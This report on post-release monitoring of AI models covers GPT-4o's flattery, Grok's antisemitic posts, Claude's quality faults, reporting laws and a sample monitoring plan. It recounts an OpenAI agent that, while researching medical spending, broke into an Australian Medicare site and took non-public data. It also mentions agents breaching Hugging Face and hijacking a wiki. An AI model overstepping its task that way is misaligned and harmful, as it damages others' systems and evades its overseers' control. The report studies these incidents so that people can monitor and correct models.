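OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI hadn't actively announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle. That probably made complaints harder to interpret, since users couldn't connect what they saw with a particular change.

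OpenAI's most important promise is to let testers' doubts stop a release, because more measurements of the same kind would probably have favoured the update again. This will also cause false alarms, since experienced testers may dislike a harmless change of tone, and OpenAI doesn't explain how strong their doubts must be. The volunteers would be useful mainly if they described their conversations in words, because users in the earlier trial had given good ratings to the same flattery.

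### Two failures that users noticed first

The table compares the GPT-4o update with two other failures from 2025: a series of antisemitic posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the longest-lasting of the three faults that made Claude's answers worse.

| | GPT-4o | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reaches users | 24 April | 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time | 5 August |
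| First to notice | Unclear; staff were reading users' feedback | Users of X, apparently | Users |
| Developer recognises a problem | By 27 April | Within 16 hours | Late August |
| Containment ends | About 29 April | 8 July, for public replies | 4 to 16 September |
| Main remedy | Prompt change, then rollback | Pause in replies, then removal of old code | Corrected routing |

Grok replies publicly to users on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update accidentally restored old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok then repeated extremist views from those posts and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the replies. Tay had run for about as long before Microsoft switched it off.

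xAI's first statement suggests that outsiders raised the alarm. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company as having acted "since being made aware of the content" and as crediting the "millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems. xAI had said in May, after an earlier scandal, that it would monitor Grok constantly. Two months later, it still needed most of a day to stop a failure that anyone on X could see.

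Claude's faults lasted much longer. The earliest one at first sent only 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic among servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The investigation began at least three weeks after the fault did.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay:

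- Its tests didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported, so it was hard to find examples.
- The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints seemed to have no common cause.
- The company had no clear way to connect complaints with its own recent changes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and nobody immediately linked them to the routine change made that day.

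Some users also had a much worse experience than the overall share of affected requests suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic had released its changes to small groups first, but this didn't prevent these faults. Having people read more might have helped, but a list of recent changes next to the graph of complaints could have taken less effort and been more useful. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

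In these three cases, the more visible failures ended sooner. Grok's posts were public and obviously offensive. GPT-4o's flattery appeared in private chats, but people could recognise it and post screenshots. Many of Claude's bad answers probably looked like ordinary mistakes. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest developers should spend most of their monitoring effort on failures that users can't easily recognise, since users will report the shocking ones.

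### Choosing a remedy

A developer usually has several remedies and can use a quick one to contain the failure while preparing a slower one. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Speed | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Hours | Blocks bad replies before anyone sees them | The model still writes them, and some get through |
| Prompt change | Minutes to hours | Gives the model new standing instructions | May not overcome what the model learned in training |
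| Feature limit | Minutes to hours | Closes the part of the product where the failure happens | The failure may continue elsewhere |
| Rollback | Hours to a day | Restores the previous version | Restores that version's faults too |
| Retraining | Usually weeks or months | Changes the model itself | Slow, and may cause new failures |
| Shutdown | Minutes | Stops all output | Stops the useful answers as well |
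| Notice to those harmed | Days or longer | Lets people correct what they did on bad advice | The developer has to know whom to contact |

xAI used several of these within a few days. It deleted posts, said it was filtering out hate speech before Grok posted anything, paused the public replies, removed the old instructions and published Grok's system prompt. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to Grok privately while its account on X was frozen. That is a feature limit rather than a shutdown. It makes sense if the fault lies in how Grok handles posts on X, as xAI concluded, but it would be inadequate if the fault lay in the model.

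Musk gave reason to suspect the model. On 12 July, the day of xAI's apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the large general-purpose model underneath a chatbot. In the same post, quoted by Maginative, he said the next one should be much better.

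Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had reached a similar view before xAI published its explanation. She said that a fix would probably require retraining and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids", according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (Value the Markets).

Both explanations could be partly right. The old instructions may have triggered the posts on 7 July, and the model may have been unusually easy to push in that direction. In that case, removing the instructions ends this failure but leaves the model vulnerable to other bad prompts. A developer needs to know the cause of a failure to repair it, but not to contain it.

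OpenAI was more optimistic about changing the prompt. It believed that its change on the Sunday night would quickly reduce much of the harm from GPT-4o's flattery, though it published no rates from before and after. It began the rollback the next day. That order is sensible because a prompt change is quick and easy to reverse, and the rollback removes the faulty model even if the new instructions don't work.

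Rollback works best when the previous version is known to be good and is still available. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6 Astra because of a minor fault, for example, users might have gone back to a model much less resistant to instructions that attackers hide in web pages. A developer that updates its model every few hours may find that the last five versions have the same fault.

Developers seem to pay least attention to the people who received the bad output. OpenAI and Anthropic published explanations, and Anthropic used *Model output quality* (2025) to tell users about the faults as it found them. But Willison quoted Anthropic's description of the 5 August fault only on 9 September, after the company had deployed a fix. Neither company mentions in its account contacting affected people individually.

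A public notice is probably enough for somebody who got a badly written program, but it's less adequate for someone who left a job after ChatGPT encouraged the idea. To reach that person, OpenAI would have to search private conversations for people who might have been harmed, which many users would dislike. As a compromise, OpenAI could show everyone who used the faulty version a short message that describes the problem and advises them to reconsider any important decision that version had encouraged.

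### Checking that a repair worked

A developer needs to keep monitoring after a repair. In Anthropic's third fault, a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for computer chips) sometimes caused the system to drop the most probable next piece of text. Anthropic found the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and rolled back the change for that model on 12 September. Without continued monitoring, Opus 3 users might have had the fault for much longer.

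The company couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change for that model too. This was reasonable because the fault was inconsistent. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result, so failing to reproduce the fault was weak evidence that it was absent. In such cases, if a rollback has little downside, the developer may as well do it.

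An earlier repair had also helped hide this fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system occasionally dropped the most probable piece of text, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, which then began to affect users. Teams should therefore monitor the removal of an old fix as they would a new release.

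Showing that a repair worked usually takes more data than noticing the failure did. Six cases were enough for an alarm in the earlier example of calculator hacking, and a failure rate of 35 per 100,000 turns produces that many in about 17,000 turns. To show with 95% confidence that a repair has cut the rate by at least nine tenths, to 3.5 per 100,000 or lower, the team would need about 86,000 turns with no cases. Even if the repair has cut the rate to 1.7 per 100,000, there is a 77% chance that at least one case will appear in those turns, so the team should plan for a considerably larger sample.

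The team should also use the same grader and the same kind of random sample as before. Complaints are a poor guide once a company has announced a fix, because people may stop complaining whether or not it worked.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

When an AI agent damages someone else's system, its developer may be unable to contain the damage alone. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Although this happened before any launch, it shows how much time a developer can lose after discovering a failure.

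Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare site, found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information.

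| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

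OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, only a few of which were bad. It was already slow to notice such breaches. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face only a week after it happened. Better monitoring of agents while they work might have shortened the 54 days to hours.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew by 12 August that its agent had found a weakness in a government server, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Only the Australian government could fix the weakness, and it didn't know that the weakness existed. OpenAI may have wanted to establish what the agent had done before getting in touch, but it could have sent a two-sentence warning before finishing its investigation.

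OpenAI caused further delay by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Government procedures then added more than a week, so the prime minister's office and several national security bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government's security agencies had also failed to notice the break-in.

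In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the prime minister says that OpenAI took "way too long" and that the nature of the notice was also unacceptable. The government closed the site, moved its data to more secure systems, and announced an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the agents' conduct and for its own response. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, describes this as an admission that OpenAI had bungled the response. Xinhua reported in *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) that the model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards on public products. Albanese said that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach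 became public.

### Duties to report incidents

Laws on AI incidents mostly set a deadline for telling a government. These are the main deadlines for developers of the most advanced models, as of December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents | Yes |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
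| New York | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

A September report by Fortune (2026) attributes the EU figures to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. But Article 55 only requires reports "without undue delay", and the deadlines are in the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Developers send these reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked, but wouldn't say when.

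The 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 starts when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident". The term roughly covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers to escape control in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026).

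These rules would have done little in the cases described here. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's posts and Claude's faults almost certainly fall outside California's definition. Fortune wrote in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one with the German wiki, which is consistent with such a narrow definition.

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't speed up detection. OpenAI could have taken another six months to find the Medicare breach without triggering a 15-day deadline. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on the 27th, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But even if the breach had qualified as an incident, OpenAI would have owed its report to officials in Brussels or California, who couldn't have closed the hole in the Australian server. It would also help to require developers to warn the owner of an affected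 system directly, within a day or two of discovery and before they finish investigating.

Developers can disclose more than the law requires. After news of other misbehaving agents, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company.

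The framework includes cases where models act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight, so it can cover incidents where nobody is hurt. However, it is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it. The company published it six days after its email to Services Australia, and the Australian public learned of the Medicare breach eight days later, from the prime minister.

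## How long to watch closely, and who is responsible

A deadline for reporting incidents doesn't specify how long a developer should keep looking for them. At the workshops held by Rao and colleagues, participants asked how often to monitor, whether "continuous" monitoring means literally continuous, and whether to monitor on a schedule or in response to events. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions and give no figures. Medicines regulators chose years ago to use both a schedule and events.

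### The black triangle

Clinical trials miss side effects for much the same reason that pre-release tests miss a chatbot's failures. Trials involve relatively few patients for a relatively short time, so they find only the more common effects, according to *The Black Triangle Scheme* (2009) by the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator. In the EU and the UK, a new medicine's leaflet therefore carries a black triangle and a sentence saying that regulators are monitoring it especially closely.

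The European Commission's *National and European Medicines Agency experience regarding the list of medicines* (2019) sets out the EU rules. The triangle is compulsory for medicines with a new active substance, new biological medicines, medicines approved on conditions or in exceptional circumstances, and medicines whose makers still owe a safety study. If newness is the only reason, the triangle lasts five years. Otherwise it stays until the maker has met its obligations. The European Medicines Agency recently removed the cancer drug Brukinsa from its *List of medicines under additional monitoring*, which it updates every month, because the drug's five years were up.

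The triangle typically lasts five years in the UK too, and regulators can extend it, according to the MHRA's reply to a freedom of information request, *FOI 23/1013 Black Triangle Medication* (2024). The EU rules may change. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that a new medicines regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly apply from December 2028. The drug safety chapter of a February draft of the regulation from the Council of the European Union (2026) contains no such list, but the rules on it could appear elsewhere in the two laws.

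It is unclear whether the triangle works. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, counted reports of side effects for 12 months before and after 11 active substances joined the EU list. None showed a sudden increase. For two of the five new substances, reports rose gradually, by 10% and 13% a month. The best evidence that the triangle has an effect comes from one of these two, which is sold both as Xgeva, for cancer patients with bone disease, and as Prolia, which had no triangle. Reports about Prolia didn't change. The other six substances were on the list because their makers had to carry out a safety study. Reports fell for three of them and didn't change for the rest.

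The study by Segec and colleagues is small because 68 of the 79 eligible substances had too few reports to include. Every medicine in it had been on sale for at least a year before it got the triangle, so the study offers almost no evidence about medicines that carry the triangle from their first day, which is the case most like a chatbot's launch.

A survey of 2,918 patients and health workers suggests why the effect might be weak. Only 30% of patients had ever seen the triangle. While 88% of respondents said they would definitely or probably report a side effect of a medicine with a triangle, only 37% of the 227 who had reported one said the triangle had influenced them. Regulators didn't always treat the reports differently either, since 60% of EU member states had no way to pick out those about medicines on the list.

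The list also grew from 105 medicines in April 2013 to 2,099 in December 2016. Of those 2,099, 88% were listed because of a safety study, including many that doctors had prescribed for years. The Commission concluded that the evidence didn't show whether the scheme improved the reporting or detection of side effects.

A chatbot's developer could still copy two features of the scheme. Close monitoring has a default end date, which regulators can postpone, and a product released with unfinished obligations stays under observation until its maker has met them. Copying the label seems less promising, because a banner saying "new model, please report problems" would be easy to add but might not produce many more reports.

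The comparison doesn't hold for the length of monitoring, because a medicine keeps the same active substance for as long as it carries the triangle. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months, but five years of special attention to GPT-5 would last until August 2030. A popular chatbot also has more conversations in a day than many medicines have patients in a year.

Drug regulators depend on doctors and patients to send in reports, and Segec and colleagues had to estimate the number of patients largely from sales. A chatbot's developer usually has the conversations and knows exactly how many there were. However, it is monitoring its own product, whereas reports about medicines go into a database that public authorities run.

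### A plan for a million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and a new version now reaches all users after a small staged release. There is no published standard for how much to monitor it, so the figures in this plan are illustrative.

| | First 24 hours | Days 2 to 7 | Days 8 to 30 | Days 31 to 90 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked for severe harm | All | All | All | All | Judgement |
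| Scored for other behaviours | 200,000 | 100,000 a day | 50,000 a day | 20,000 a day | Judgement, informed by calculation |
| Read by people, besides severe flags | 2,000 | 1,000 a day | 300 a day | 100 a day | Evidence that people should read some; judgement on how many |
| Staff | An engineer and a safety specialist at work day and night | The same pair by day, on call at night | One of them on call at all hours | The normal on-call rota | Judgement |
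| Scheduled decisions | Every two hours | Daily | Twice a week | Weekly | Judgement, informed by calculation |
| Who may halt the release | Either person on duty, alone | Either of the pair, alone | The person on call, alone | The person on call, alone | Some evidence, from a few cases |

The four periods roughly match how long people took to notice known failures: hours for Tay and Grok, days for GPT-4o's flattery, weeks for Claude's faults, and possibly months for emotional dependence. But these are a few famous cases, and nobody seems to have tested a schedule like this one against a steadier one.

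The size of the sample determines how quickly the team will notice a change. Suppose graders score one reply in each sampled conversation, and the team uses the cumulative sum chart from the calculator hacking example, with its forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. These are the average times to an alarm:

| Conversations scored | Rate jumps to 35.2 | Rate doubles to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 a day | 2.4 hours | 2.6 days |
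| 100,000 a day | 4.8 hours | 5 days |
| 50,000 a day | 10 hours | 10 days |
| 20,000 a day | 1 day | 26 days |

By the third month, the team will still catch a large jump in the rate of a behaviour within about a day but may take nearly four weeks to notice a doubling. The longer delay is tolerable if the rate started low and the behaviour does little harm. Any behaviour that could kill somebody belongs in the check that covers every conversation.

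Making decisions every two hours on the first day also suits the sample size. Graders score about 16,700 conversations in that time, almost enough to find six cases of a behaviour as common as calculator hacking. Meeting every ten minutes would mostly mean looking at noise. An alarm can still trigger a decision between meetings.

Automated checks miss some failures, so people should also read as many unflagged conversations as the company can find readers for. At three minutes each, 2,000 conversations take 100 hours to read, which 17 people could finish in about six hours.

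Reading severe flags takes additional time. If the check wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, people have to read about 100 false flags a day, or four an hour. An on-call engineer can't do that overnight and still sleep, so the company needs someone awake to read them at all hours throughout the 90 days, perhaps in another time zone.

Most of the monitoring work decreases over the 90 days, but the person on duty keeps the power to halt the release throughout. If the failure rate and traffic are the same, an hour's delay in deciding allows as many bad replies on day 80 as on day one. Incidents such as the Medicare breach, where people lost weeks after discovering the problem, support this part of the plan. Restarting the release is less urgent, so it can require a senior manager's approval. The company should keep the previous version ready to run for all 90 days, because otherwise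 the person on duty can only shut the chatbot down.

### When to do less, and when to start again

The team should not reduce its effort before the dates in the plan, and it should first meet three conditions, which are also a matter of judgement.

The team can stop watching a behaviour so closely once its rate is low enough, allowing for chance. Suppose that by the end of the first week graders have scored 800,000 conversations and people have confirmed 20 cases of the behaviour, or 2.5 per 100,000. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6. If the team decided before the launch to accept 5 per 100,000, it can watch less closely. If it decided on 3, it should keep watching closely, even though the measured rate is below the limit. If the grader misses many cases, the team has to raise the 3.6 to account for them.

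**People have stopped finding new kinds of failure.** A method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates what share of failures belong to kinds nobody has seen yet, based on the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose readers have gone through 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 40 failures of nine kinds, two of which appeared only once. Then about 2 in 40 future failures, or 5%, will be of an unknown kind, which is 67 per 100,000 conversations, or about 670 a day at a million conversations a day. The estimate is very rough with so few cases, but it shows that a team can have excellent figures for every behaviour on its list and still miss hundreds of failures a day.

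**Chatbot use has settled.** The team can check this by comparing the mix of topics, languages and conversation lengths from one week to the next. This takes at least two weeks because weekends differ from weekdays, so the team has to base the reductions in monitoring after the first day and the first week on the other two conditions.

A team can scale back different kinds of monitoring at different times. It might score fewer conversations for rudeness after a week but keep checking for emotional reliance at the original rate for three months.

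Rao and colleagues also quote a researcher who asks whether testing should stop once a more powerful model is in use. Testing should continue while people still use the old model, because the remaining users may be a small and unusual group, such as businesses that never updated their software, and people may still find new ways to misuse it. The check for severe harm should run until no one uses the model.

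When something important changes, the team should return to the first-day level, but often only for some of the traffic:

| Event | What returns to the first-day level |
|---|---|
| New model | Everything |
| New system prompt | A random sample of all conversations, for several days |
| New tool or connection | Conversations that use it |
| New audience, such as teenagers or another country | Conversations with that group |

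Restarting the whole plan after every change would be impractical. In October 2026, a team that started again with each of OpenAI's four additions to ChatGPT would never have got past day 12. Close monitoring would have become permanent, and staff would probably have stopped taking it seriously, just as the black triangle that marks medicines under additional monitoring means little when 2,099 medicines carry it. Of the four additions, only GPT-6 would restart the whole plan.

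Concentrating on part of the traffic also makes the sample more useful. If 3% of conversations use a new calendar connection, that is 30,000 a day, and graders can score them all. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would include only about 600 of them.

Small technical changes, like the one that made Claude's faults worse, are harder to handle because a team can't treat each one as a launch. At a minimum, the team should mark every change on its graphs and run its fixed test prompts afterwards.

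### Who monitors what

Participants at the NIST workshops also asked who should monitor AI systems, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The company that can see a failure often cannot repair it.

Suppose a city council builds a chatbot on a developer's model to answer questions about housing benefit. After the developer updates the model, the chatbot starts giving last year's application deadline.

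Only the council is likely to recognise the mistake, because it knows the correct date. It can't repair the model, but it should check answers about deadlines and payments, read complaints, and be ready to switch the chatbot off. It should also contact residents who may have missed out.

The **developer** can repair the model but may never see the conversations, since some agreements with business customers prevent it from keeping them. It is responsible for telling customers before it changes anything, testing its models for general faults such as ignoring a date in a supplied document, and investigating what customers report. The council's contract should name a contact person on each side, so that a warning doesn't sit in a general inbox as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did.

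**Outside researchers** can put the same questions to ten councils' chatbots and publish the results. They have no product to protect, so they are useful for checking the developer's own figures. However, one workshop participant observed that outside evaluations "are often one-off events", which makes them poor at catching faults introduced by later updates. Developers could help by giving researchers lasting access under the same privacy rules as their own staff.

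The **government** is best placed to notice that ten councils have reported the same mistake, which points to a fault in the model. Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect data, and they draw on information sharing in other industries. A good example from medicine is the EU's database of suspected side effects, which held more than 14.5 million reports at the end of 2018, according to Segec and colleagues. By contrast, AI incident databases each use different criteria, and there is no central body to receive reports, according to papers cited by Rao and colleagues. A government doesn't need to read citizens' conversations to do this work, and it has strong privacy reasons not to.

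### Legal duties to monitor

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act makes the provider mainly responsible for monitoring a "high-risk" AI system. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. It must set up a monitoring system, write a plan for it, and actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but Article 72 doesn't set a sample size or frequency, or require more monitoring in the first weeks. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions.

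A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because millions of people use it. A chatbot that screens job applicants generally would be.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and accounts of the new dates conflict. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives December 2027 for the first group.

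But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as having applied to the second group since 2 August 2026. This may be because Article 72 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, so postponing those requirements might not have postponed the duty to monitor. Even then, it is hard to see how a provider could check its product against requirements that don't yet apply. A company that makes such products shouldn't assume it has until 2028.

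Australia's standard covers government agencies that use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* contains 12 criteria, some of them more practical than anything in Article 72. Agencies must test their systems periodically after deployment and make sure that operators know when, why and how to intervene. They must monitor for drift using measures they chose in advance. They should also look for missing data to find unintended consequences, for example by checking whether some groups of people aren't using the system at all. Reading conversations can't reveal this, because people who don't use the system have no conversations to read. The standard also suggests watching people use the system, since an agency may learn less from surveys, although they are cheaper.

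To protect sensitive data, one criterion requires agencies to ensure that a supplier doesn't use their data to improve its own products. This is reasonable, but it might make a model harder to repair, because an agency that finds a fault may have to describe it in general terms or write an artificial example for the supplier.

"Periodically" could mean every day or every year. Regulators probably can't set one monitoring frequency for both a hospital's triage system and a museum's chatbot. They could instead require each organisation to write down its monitoring schedule before launch, including the conditions for monitoring less, and to explain any departure from it. Auditors could then check the organisation's monitoring against its schedule.

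### Cost and competition

Several workshop participants mentioned the cost of monitoring, and one said that it had to become "cheap enough to be practical". Monitoring may already be cheap enough for a large chatbot. In the 90-day plan, people read 20,900 conversations at three minutes each and about 9,000 severe flags at five minutes each. That takes about 1,800 hours, roughly one person's working year, and costs about $90,000 at $50 an hour.

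The cost of graders is harder to estimate. At Clio's 2024 price of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, scoring the plan's 3.15 million sampled conversations would cost about $1,500, and checking all 90 million for severe harm about $44,000. Graders that look for 20 behaviours in long conversations would cost more, though prices have probably fallen since 2024. Altogether, monitoring comes to about 0.15 cents per conversation, excluding on-call staff and the cost of building the system. AI agents that work for hours will cost much more to monitor than chatbots, because a person or a model has to read everything they did.

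Finding suitable people may be harder than paying for them. Rao and colleagues report difficulties in hiring experts and training existing staff. One of their participants said an organisation can take months to approve a study involving people, even one exempt from full review. A study of a model's first month therefore needs approval well before launch.

Competition makes companies less willing to monitor, even when they can afford it. A developer that pauses a release to investigate an alarm may lose customers to a rival that didn't check for problems. Monitoring can also make a careful company look worse. If two chatbots fail equally often, a team that scores 200,000 conversations will find about ten times as many failures as one that scores 20,000. Companies should therefore publish the number of conversations they checked alongside the number of failures. They should also avoid rewarding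 staff for a low failure count, since the easiest way to lower it is to weaken the grader. Workshop participants described this problem as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people try to control it.

Small organisations have too few conversations to show quickly that a failure is rare. Suppose a housing charity's chatbot has 100 conversations a day. One employee can read them all in five hours, and doing so for the first week would be well worth it. But to show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 conversations, the charity would need about 300,000 conversations without a case, which would take more than eight years.

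A small deployer can't measure rare failures and shouldn't have to try. It should ask the developer for their rates and check for mistakes that only it would recognise, such as a wrong address for the night shelter. It should also choose a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one, because it needs to know when the model changes. Charities that use the same model could pool what they find, provided they remove personal details first.

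### Models that nobody can recall

Much of the plan is impossible for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A workshop participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If the developer finds a dangerous fault on the second day, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but every existing copy will keep working.

People can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. One participant warned that these modified models can generate child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for this.

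The developer should therefore do its closest monitoring before it releases the weights. It could first offer the model for several weeks through its own website, where it can score conversations and withdraw the model if necessary. It would publish the weights only after meeting the conditions for reducing monitoring. This trial would reveal ordinary failures, such as flattery or invented facts, but not what people will do after retraining the model, so the developer should also pay skilled testers to try removing the safeguards. No later discovery could undo the release, so for a capability that could cause mass deaths, the developer needs much stronger evidence of safety than it would for a model it can switch off.

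After the release, responsibility moves largely to whoever runs the model. A company that offers it to the public through its own service has access to the conversations and can stop the service, so it can follow the same plan as any other chatbot provider. A hospital that runs it on its own machines has a simpler monitoring task because the system changes only when the hospital changes it, but no developer will notice faults on the hospital's behalf. The original developer can still collect reports, watch for modified versions on model-sharing sites, and warn users about faults. Someone who runs a modified copy privately may have no one monitoring them.
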